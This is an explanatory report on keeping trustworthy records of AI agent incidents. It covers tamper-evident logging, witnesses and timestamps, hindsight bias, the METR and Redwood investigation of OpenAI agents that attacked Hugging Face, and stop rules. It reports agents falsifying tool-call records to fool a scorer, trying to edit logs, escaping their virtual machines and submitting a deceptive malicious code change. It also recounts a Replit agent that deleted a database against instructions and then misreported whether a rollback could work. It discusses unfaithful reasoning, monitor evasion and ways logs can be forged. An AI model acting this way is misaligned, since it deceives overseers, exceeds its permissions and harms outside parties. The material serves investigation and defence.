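*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log built on a tree like this for settings where nobody trusts the logger. Clients send events to the logger, and auditors repeatedly ask it to prove that a given entry is still there and that the current log extends the one they saw before. Suppose an auditor saved the root h₁₂₃₄ when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The logger supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the auditor checks that H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈) equals the new root. If someone had changed one of the first four entries, the logger could not find a value that passes this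 check.

In Crosby and Wallach's tests, the tree handled more than 1,750 events and more than 8,000 audits per second. The 1,000 agents in the storage example would produce about 23 records per second on average, so the tree was already fast enough in 2009. Having auditors matters more than speed, because the proofs expose a change only if someone requests them.

The best-known application is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Website owners can search these logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their site's name. Agents' logs are mostly confidential, so they would not have a comparable group of interested readers. Outsiders could check that the company hadn't changed or removed old entries, but they couldn't judge whether the entries were true.

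### Outside witnesses

A company could also keep two internally consistent versions of a log and show one to a regulator and the other to the customer whose accounts it lost. Neither the regulator nor the customer could detect this from their own copy, but they would if they compared roots, so the usual defence is to compare them routinely.

A witness is an outside party to which the company regularly sends its latest root. The witness checks that the new log extends the previous one, then signs the root and keeps it. Auditors accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. A witness handles a few hundred bytes at a time and doesn't see the entries, so a university, an evaluation group or even a rival developer could be one.

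Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to place a root, or another summary of the log, beyond the company's control.

| Method | What outsiders must trust | What the parties must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The company signs a summary and sends it out | The company's signing key | How to recognise the key |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use |
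| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Nothing, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues |

Their own system uses a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. They tested it by creating forks, second versions of a log that depart from the first, from ten different starting points. The checking software detected all ten forks when roots were on the blockchain, but none without an outside record.

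"Nothing" in the last row is not strictly accurate, because anyone can add entries to a blockchain, and a verifier has to know which account and which contract (a small program on the blockchain) belong to the company. The prototype leaves this to a separate announcement, such as a signed statement from the company. A company could again keep two logs by announcing one account to the regulator and another to its customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues also did not test the system against a timestamping authority or a transparency log, so their finding that only the blockchain allows neutral verification applies only to the set-ups they compared.

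They concede that the other methods may be cheaper and simpler for parties who can agree on a referee in advance, as a developer can usually do with its regulator or outside evaluators. The blockchain is more useful between strangers. OpenAI and Hugging Face were closer to being strangers in July, since Hugging Face had no role in the evaluation and no reason to arrange beforehand how to verify OpenAI's agent logs.

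### Establishing the time

A chain fixes the order of entries within one log, but the times in those entries come from the logger's clock. That clock may be wrong, or someone may have set it back. If the clock on db-7 runs three seconds behind the agent's, the deletion will appear to precede the command that caused it. When logged times are unreliable, investigators have to estimate when events happened. The message counts in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, are based on reconstructed times that may contain small errors.

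Computers usually synchronise their clocks with the Network Time Protocol. Sharif's draft recommends this, along with monitoring for drift and comparing the agent's timestamps with those of outside systems, such as the servers that provide its tools. It also requires that timestamps within a session never go backwards. This rule would reveal careless forgery, but not a clock that is wrong by the same amount throughout.

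Hashes can show the order of events in two different logs. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' format, an agent that takes on a task from another agent records the hash of the request from the other agent's log. Nobody could have computed that hash before the request was logged, so the request was logged before the entry that contains its hash, even if the logs' timestamps suggest otherwise.

The company needs an outside party to confirm when a record existed. The standard method is RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001 for trusted timestamps. The company computes the hash of a record, or the root hash of a whole log, and sends it to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result, called a token, without ever seeing the record. Years later, anyone with the record can hash it again, compare the result with the hash in the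 token, and check the authority's signature.

This moves the trust to the authority, which can produce a token with a false date if it is dishonest. Anyone who steals its signing key can do the same. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had already proposed a remedy in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). In their scheme, the service links each timestamp to earlier ones issued to other customers, so it can't insert a backdated document without changing timestamps those customers already hold. Publishing an occasional hash in a newspaper fixes the whole series, because nobody can retrieve every printed copy.

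An outside timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. Suppose a developer has its shutdown rules timestamped on 1 June and an incident follows on 11 September. The timestamp proves that the developer didn't invent the rules after the incident. But the rules could be years older than the timestamp, which doesn't prove that they were in force or that they were the only version. A developer could timestamp one rule that required a shutdown and another that forbade it, then produce whichever suited the outcome. This would be harder if the developer had to keep every version in a single log whose roots went to witnesses.

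Sometimes the suspicion is that a record is older than it should be. A developer that has to test its emergency shutdown on 1 October might present the log of a successful test from last spring with new dates. A fresh public random value can rule this out. Public services called randomness beacons publish unpredictable numbers at fixed intervals. If r is the number that a beacon published at 09:00 on 1 October, the developer can include it in the first entry:

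h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r ‖ e₁)

Nobody could have computed h₁ before 09:00, and every later hash in the chain depends on h₁. If a timestamping authority signs the last hash at 09:30, all the hashes were computed between 09:00 and 09:30. This assumes that nobody at the beacon disclosed the number early. To guard against that, a developer could combine numbers from two beacons.

The random value r dates only the hashing. The developer could still take last spring's text, put r in front of it, and hash everything again at 09:05. The log can show when the test took place only if r affects what happens during the test. For example, the rules for the test could use r to choose which running copies the staff must stop first. The log of an old test would then almost certainly show the wrong copies being stopped first.

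### What the protection costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* is one of the few systems for agents with published measurements of all these layers. The prototype intercepts each tool call and records many of the same facts as the earlier sample record for db-7. It leaves out reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. After every 100 entries it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch:

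Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The 32-byte value Rₜ goes onto the blockchain with a pointer to the previous value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next value's pointer no longer matches the value before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers one at a time and ran each version 30 times on logs of up to 10,000 artificial events. To test detection, they altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two.

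| Version | Typical time per entry | Slowest 1% take at least | Size per entry | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20 µs | 31 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6 µs | 10 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48 µs | 77 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 49 µs | 4 ms | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain | 48 µs | 30 ms | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

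The hash chain missed tampering at one position in ten, the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. There were no false alarms. The slow 1% of entries are those that complete a batch, when the software builds the tree and prepares the blockchain transaction.

For the 1,000 agents with 2 million records a day, the full protection would take about 11 more minutes of processing time a day than structured logging alone, mostly for the blockchain transactions. It would also add 36 bytes of storage per record, or 72 MB a day, compared with 40 GB for the text itself. The delays were smaller when the team replayed 38 events from real coding agents, because real entries had fewer fields to fill in.

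The detection rates mainly show that the code worked correctly in the tested cases, because a changed entry is mathematically guaranteed to have a different hash. The test apparently altered entries without recomputing the later hashes, since otherwise the chain alone would not have detected any changes. If an insider rebuilt the chain and the trees, only comparison with the outside record could reveal the tampering.

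An intruder can still rewrite entries that haven't yet gone into an outside record, so larger batches leave more history exposed. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, that is at most 100 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, assuming particular fees and a particular currency price. At the cheaper rate, 2 million events a day would cost about $46. A company could reduce that to about $3.30 a day by combining the roots of all its agents into one tree and publishing a single value every minute.

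Ordinary file handling can destroy log records even when nobody attacks the log. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested the log of a system that checks agents' actions before they run. When actions ran one at a time, the log recorded every step. When two processes wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without any error message. The loss was 21.93% with four processes and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were damaged. Jing then made each process lock the file, write its record in one piece and wait until the disk had stored it. No records were lost in five repetitions with each number of processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

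These figures come from one author's preprint and one Windows computer, and another system might lose more or fewer records. The fault is easy to overlook because software that reads the log skips damaged lines unless someone programs it to count them. Jing doesn't describe a hash chain, which would have revealed the loss of any record that a later one was already linked to, but not whether a bug or an attack caused it. A chain would not have revealed the loss of a record that vanished before another was linked to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the problem by sending all entries through a single writer, and Sharif avoids it by giving each parallel path its own chain.

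Searching a long log also takes time. In a log of 50,000 lines, Jing's system took 164 milliseconds to find a recent record and 676 to find the oldest. Reading backwards from the end cut the time to under a millisecond for the recent record, but only to 228 milliseconds for the oldest. The 1,000 agents would produce 50,000 records in 36 minutes, so a log on that scale needs an index from the beginning.

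### False, missing and deleted entries

All these methods protect an entry only once it is in the log. If the logger writes a false entry, the chain preserves it and the timestamp dates it just as they would a true one. Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept Schneier and Kelsey's limit, that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has fully taken over the logging machine.

Events that never reached the logger are just as hard to detect. *Agent Flight Recorder* doesn't guarantee a complete log, and an action that bypasses the monitored route to the tools leaves neither an entry nor a gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running that route inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, but they haven't built this. An easier check, which any company could do now, is to compare the agent's log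 with other records, such as the database's own list of commands, the network traffic or the cloud provider's bill. For example, if the database executed 50 commands for the agent and the agent's log has 49, the log is missing at least one command.

A log with its last entries removed still forms a valid chain. Sharif's draft recommends ending every session with a closing record that gives the number of entries and one hash for the whole session. If that record is missing, an intruder may have cut off the end of the log, but a crash has the same effect. Frequent outside timestamps help more, since a company can't plausibly deny entries whose root a witness already holds. Someone has to check that the roots arrive on schedule, because a company could delay them while it revises the latest entries.

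Allowing lawful deletion also gives a company a way to hide evidence. Sharif's format replaces a deleted record with a tombstone, which breaks the link to the next record. The tombstone therefore includes the original record's hash, and verifiers are supposed to accept the break, but they cannot tell whether the deleted record contained personal data or evidence against the company. *Agent Flight Recorder* chains only a small record containing the content's hash and stores the encrypted content separately. The company can then destroy the content without breaking the chain, but outsiders still have to trust its stated reason. It would be reasonable to require a second person outside the team under investigation to approve such deletions.

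Finally, an agent may be able to reach the logger. In the system that Jing tested, the log was stored outside the area where the agent could write. The sandbox blocked attempts to write elsewhere, but in one test it allowed an agent to delete a decoy file on another drive, and no warning followed. A developer should therefore test separately whether an agent can change the log and whether the agent can delete it. In the weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the shared software service through which they exchanged messages. An administrator can usually alter a service's own logs, so records kept only on that service's disks are weaker evidence than copies sent elsewhere at the time.

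### Falsified records in the July incident

METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident. METR reports that at least 96 of them, just over 7%, contained tool-call records that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests.

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. In the reasoning the investigators saw, the aim of tampering was always to deceive the automatic scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One of the most serious examples was a harmful code contribution with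 a misleading description.

The figure of 96 is a minimum. METR searched the transcripts with AI classifiers, which missed several cases that it found later. The data also lacked a small part of the agents' activity. METR says it can't rule out larger or more skilful falsifications, which would have been harder to find.

The investigators saw no agent succeed in editing the source logs after they were written. Some agents changed log files they could reach, but those files were not the source of the transcripts. METR is fairly confident that no agent edited the source logs up to 13 July, because the agents had a long record of failed attempts. But it notes that some kinds of success would have left no trace in the transcripts, and that agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that date.

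OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile fully with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, which METR regards as the real record. OpenAI may mean only that nobody changed the stored logs later, or its graders and monitors may use other data. METR did not check OpenAI's report. It says that, as far as it knows, OpenAI ran no model to read the transcripts in this evaluation, so the falsified records could not have misled a scorer of that kind.

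A hash chain would not have exposed any of the 96 cases, since the records were false when they entered the transcript. METR observed that the agents' preparations were visible in their transcripts, so a monitor that reads whole transcripts might notice them. A second record from outside the agent's environment, such as a log on the system that receives the tool call, would be a stronger check. It would have to be well outside, because according to OpenAI, by the night of 9 July two agents had gained full control of the virtual machines meant to contain them.

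## How reliable are records made after the event

Even an unaltered log may have missing parts or false tool-call records, and it rarely shows why a person ignored an alert. Investigators then depend on records made later. People write down what they remember, and analysts assemble a reconstruction from logs, memory and other traces. Someone may also ask the AI system to explain what it did.

### What people remember

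People who know how an event ended find it hard to judge how things looked beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff told another group that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the outcome. In further experiments, the outcome still influenced participants when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't heard it.

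People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates (*"I Knew It Would Happen"*, 1975). Within about two weeks, 67% of the students showed a bias towards remembering that they had expected what they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did.

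The severity of an outcome also affects how reviewers judge the actions that preceded it. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists assess 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Some reviewers read a version in which the injury was temporary, and others read the same case with a permanent injury. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

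Witnesses also pick up details from each other. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two people in each pair different versions of a film of a crime. Each version contained details the other lacked, but the participants believed they had watched the same film. Of those who discussed it with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they had not seen themselves.

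Writing things down during the event helps, but hospital studies show that busy people keep imperfect notes. *Differences Between Handwritten and Automatic Blood Pressure Records* (Cook, McDonald and Nunziata, 1989) compared charts that anaesthetists filled in by hand during operations with automatic recordings. The handwritten values were smoother, with less extreme peaks. *When Minutes Count* (Kaye, Mancini and Truitt, 2005) examined records of in-hospital resuscitations. Some times were missing, and some intervals were negative, as if a treatment had preceded the emergency. Even careful staff can produce negative intervals if they read the time from different clocks.

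Engineers in an AI incident have an advantage over hospital staff, because a machine usually records the time of their commands and chat messages. But it doesn't record their reasons. If a reviewer asked in August why someone at OpenAI had not acted on one of the alerts from late June, both would already know about Hugging Face. The person might honestly remember more concern than they had felt, and the reviewer might think the alert was clearer than it was. Nobody can tell how large the effect would be in an engineering team from these experiments, in which students guessed about a nineteenth-century war. But it is safe to assume that the effect exists, and precautions take little effort. Responders can each write down what they saw and thought before the group meets. Reviewers can show the alert to engineers who don't know the outcome, mixed in with ordinary alerts from the same week.

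### Standards for records made at the time

A contemporaneous record is one made during the event or immediately after it. Drug manufacturers work under detailed rules for such records because an inspector may arrive years after a batch has left the factory. In *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration summarises its expectations with the acronym ALCOA: records must be attributable (a reader can tell who made the entry), legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate. The guidance also forbids the common habit of jotting results on loose paper, copying them into the official notebook and throwing the paper away. The equivalent in incident response would be writing a timeline from a private chat and then letting the chat expire.

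American courts care about timing for a different reason. They normally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement from outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records if:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, "at or near the time" of the event
- the organisation kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice
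- a custodian or another qualified witness confirms this, in testimony or by certificate
- the opposing side doesn't show that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

The rule sets no deadline in hours, and a court can exclude even a report written soon after an accident. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave a statement two days after a collision at a level crossing and died before the trial. The railway wanted to use the statement as a business record, but the Supreme Court refused to allow it because it served mainly to prepare for a lawsuit and had little to do with running a railway. An AI developer that takes notes in every incident, including minor ones, is therefore in a better position than one that starts only when its lawyers get involved.

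Log entries that a computer writes without human input are usually easier to admit as evidence. Many US courts hold that they are not hearsay because no person made a statement. The other side can still question whether the system worked properly. It is less clear how a court would treat an agent's reasoning text, which is machine-generated but reads like testimony.

People will always remember some things late, and a good system lets them add these in entries marked as late. The EU's rules on manufacturing medicines require anyone who alters an entry to sign and date the change and leave the original readable. The manual that reviewers use for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, allows delayed entries in medical records if they are permanently labelled as delayed, show their date and author, and leave all the original content in place. A late entry made this way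 is weaker evidence than one made at the time, but readers can see that and allow for it. If readers discover that someone added the same sentence to the original text without marking it, the whole record becomes suspect.

### Keeping notes during an incident

People who are trying to stop an agent can't also write a good record, so many organisations assign the record to someone else. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, calls this person the scribe in its public incident response guide. Hospitals also assign a recorder to resuscitation teams. The note-taker needs enough technical knowledge to follow the discussion but should have no repair work to do.

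The notes should record what automatic logs lack, especially what people believed and why they chose one action over another. This works only if the note-taker separates observations from inferences. For example, "The agent has lost database access" could mean that someone revoked its credentials or that someone tried an operation and saw it fail, and a reader needs to know which.

Here is how a record of the db-7 incident might begin, about twenty minutes after the deletion. All the details are invented.

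| Written (UTC) | Kind | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:34 | Observation | 14 customers have reported since 09:20 that they can't log in. | Support lead, by phone |
| 09:38 | Observation | Record 418 of the agent log: db-agent-03 deleted 3,112 rows on db-7 at 09:12. | On-call engineer, reading the log |
| 09:40 | Inference | The deletion probably caused the login failures. Nobody has yet checked whether these 14 customers were among the deleted rows. | On-call engineer |
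| 09:41 | Decision | Revoke database write access for all agents. Other agents may rely on the same wrong note. Rejected: stopping only db-agent-03. | Incident lead |
| 09:44 | Observation | Access revoked. A test write from db-agent-07 failed. | On-call engineer |
| 10:20 | Late entry, observation | At about 09:30 I restarted the login service on db-7. It made no difference. From memory; the time may be five minutes out. | On-call engineer |
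| 10:25 | Correction to 09:34 | 11 customers, not 14. Three had reported twice. The original entry stands. | Support lead |

The 09:40 entry matters most if the inference turns out to be wrong. Without it, a later reader might think the team knew the cause at 09:41, when it was acting on a reasonable guess. The record of the rejected option at 09:41 is useful for a similar reason. After the event, people can easily say that stopping one agent would have been enough and forget why it didn't seem so at the time.

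The 10:20 entry is useful, although its writer might be tempted to omit it because the restart achieved nothing. A restart can destroy data in a machine's working memory, and without the entry, investigators who found a gap at 09:30 would wonder whether the agent had caused it.

A chat channel can serve as the record if its settings prevent silent editing and automatic deletion. Gaps usually come from calls, where people make decisions aloud and nobody types them. The note-taker should repeat each decision back and record the answer.

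### Rebuilding the July incident

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the most detailed public example of a reconstruction from AI logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They had planned a single two-day visit.

They worked from the transcripts and a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. It contained about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million had names starting with "zz", the agents' usual way of marking a message. Most of these were fragments of larger files. Once reassembled, they came to over 70,000 messages and files.

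The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 of them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test the selection, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. A closer search by OpenAI matched six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 attack-related messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

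For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It supplied every transcript from 7 to 13 July in which an agent taking ExploitGym, the hacking test, had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 including those from the first set. The new search changed the findings substantially. In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt writes that the team learned about the falsified tool calls, the main coordinating agent and the structure of the agents' projects only during this visit. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, its report would have missed all three.

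The investigators repeated their test on the larger set. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to an agent but not to the action. One remained unexplained. METR concludes that the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because the sample is small, the figure of 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, but a separate estimate supports the figure. By that estimate, container resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board from the transcripts. A container is the closed software environment in which an agent runs its commands, and a reset returned it to an earlier state and wiped the latest part of the transcript. Other transcripts are incomplete because they stop early.

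These percentages are easy to misquote. METR's estimate covers one kind of activity during one week, in the data METR received, so it doesn't establish what share of its logs OpenAI kept overall. Kahn (2026), however, in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs.

#### Working out the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't recover all the timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could tell which agent had discovered a technique and which had copied it.

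The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. They then assumed the steps between those moments were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they would estimate 14:05 for step 110. The estimate is off when one step takes much longer than the rest. If the agent spent eight of the ten minutes waiting at step 105, step 110 really happened closer to 14:09.

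METR checked the method by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 attempts, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. METR points out that this test overstates the method's accuracy, since known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually has close neighbours. METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the agent had seen were accurate to within seconds, and the ten that were estimated were accurate to within a few minutes.

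METR's times are good enough to show that the attack began on 11 July and peaked that afternoon, but they are less reliable for deciding which agent acted first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent that made the technique popular. METR says the other agents may never have heard about these early successes, but that its times could also be wrong. OpenAI was able to retrieve 20 exact times on request, so at least some existed outside the transcripts. Including a time in every record would have made estimating the times unnecessary and added a few bytes per action.

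#### AI agents as investigators

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and about 32 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

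Much of this analysis was poor. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

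The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics". The first analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second opinion, another analyst replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told The New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous" (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, carried by The Indian Express).

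The analysts also had a conflict of interest, if that term fits a model, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol too. METR found no case of an analyst lying but says it might not have noticed one. It would have been useful to have a model from another developer check at least a sample.

The investigators read the most important passages themselves, so some findings are much more reliable than others. The quotations from the agents' reasoning are reliable, and they are enough to establish that agents knew the attack was outside their task. Counts are less reliable. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier, as does the statement that no agent alerted a human. Findings that something did *not* happen deserve the most caution, because they depend on an AI analyst that had already missed things in plain view. Greenblatt half-jokingly called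 the project a "slop-vestigation". He also warns that the difficulty of understanding such incidents seems to be growing faster than the help that better AI can give.

#### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The safeguards, the full extent of the damage and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period the investigators were allowed to examine as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, so Fortune's dates are fair in practice. The period excluded the message boards the agents used during training, which went back to May, and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

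The investigators could study the logs only on the premises, and they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The day before the first visit, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this included being able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could do neither, and the investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

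OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had over a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the authors paraphrased some of the rest. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

Critics objected to nearly all of this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope. In letters, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) said that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, and the Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had failed to release the logs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts".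 He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the trade secrets argument because investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

METR partly replies in the report itself, stating on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the credits. It says that OpenAI answered questions openly and twice invited the team back with more data. In a footnote, METR admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. OpenAI told the New York Times that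 the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the experience to improve its support for future investigations.

The footnote is unusually candid, but it also supports the critics' case, since an aviation investigator doesn't need the manufacturer's goodwill to be allowed into the next crash site. Nothing suggests that METR's findings are false, and several are very unflattering to OpenAI. But readers can't tell what a freer report would have emphasised, and the statement about redactions covers only what the investigators had seen, not the evidence from outside the agreed period.

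### When an AI explains itself

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Although he had told it to make no more changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, and it rated the severity of its mistake at 95 out of 100. It also told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

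News reports widely repeated the agent's confession that it had panicked, although this was the least useful part of its answers because nothing could confirm it. Anyone could check the deletion in the database, and the agent's claim about the rollback was also checkable, and false. When asked why it did something, a language model generates a plausible reply from the conversation so far and from patterns in its training data, rather than retrieving a stored record of its motives. In that data, programmers who destroy a database often write that they panicked. An angry question also makes an apology more likely than a technical diagnosis.

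A language model can give a wrong account of how it reached a correct answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

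Reasoning text that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives later on request, because nobody has yet told the model what went wrong. The reasoning text can still omit the real cause. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

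A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so those figures do not mean that three-quarters of an agent's reasoning is false. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models to compare two things in both orders, and looked for contradictory answers that the models had justified with plausible arguments. GPT-4o mini gave such answers for 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on gave them for 0.04%. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

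The July transcripts fit this pattern. The agents' schemes took days and many steps, and they appear at length in the reasoning text. The rarity of written reasoning about deceiving people is weaker evidence, because an agent may choose a harmless-sounding title without writing down any reasoning.

An agent may also lack the information to give a true account. Two of the 100 messages that METR traced came from an agent whose container was later reset, which wiped the messages from its memory and its transcript. The agent then found them on the board and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. If an investigator had asked whether it wrote them, it could have answered honestly and been wrong.

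Investigators can still use such explanations as leads. They should ask open questions before mentioning the damage, keep the exact wording of each question and answer, and check each factual claim against another record. METR argued on 6 October 2026 that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore treat the tools for observing these systems as security-critical.

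Running the model again is usually more informative than asking it to explain what it did. In the db-7 case, an engineer could restore the agent's input from just before the deletion, replace the database with a dummy and run the step fifty times. The engineer could then remove the outdated memory note and run the step fifty more times. If the agent deletes the accounts in most of the first runs and none of the second, the note was very probably the cause, whatever explanation the agent gave. This works only if the log holds the exact checkpoint, settings and inputs, and if the developer keeps the model available for investigators to run.

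## Deciding in advance when to stop and who decides

A stop rule specifies in advance which warnings lead to a stop, who decides, and by what deadline. A promise to "pause any system that behaves dangerously" leaves all three open, so an engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning would have to settle them alone, during a run that colleagues want to finish.

### The parts of a stop rule

A complete rule includes a trigger, a severity level, a time limit, a decider and a deputy. The trigger combines a signal (what a person or monitor observes) with a threshold (how much of it is enough to act on). The rule also specifies what happens if nobody answers and what must be true before the system may run again. Here is an invented rule for AI agents in a closed test environment.

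| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Applies to | Every training or evaluation run in which a model can use tools |
| Signal | A network log, a monitor or an employee indicates that an agent contacted an address outside the approved list. A monitor that goes silent for five minutes also counts. |
| Threshold | One request that left the environment, even if the agent learned nothing from it, or three blocked attempts by the same run within an hour |
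| Severity | Level 3 of 4. Level 4 if a second run does the same, or if the agent used a credential that nobody gave it. |
| First step | Software pauses the run at once and preserves its state and logs. |
| Time limit | 30 minutes from the alert |
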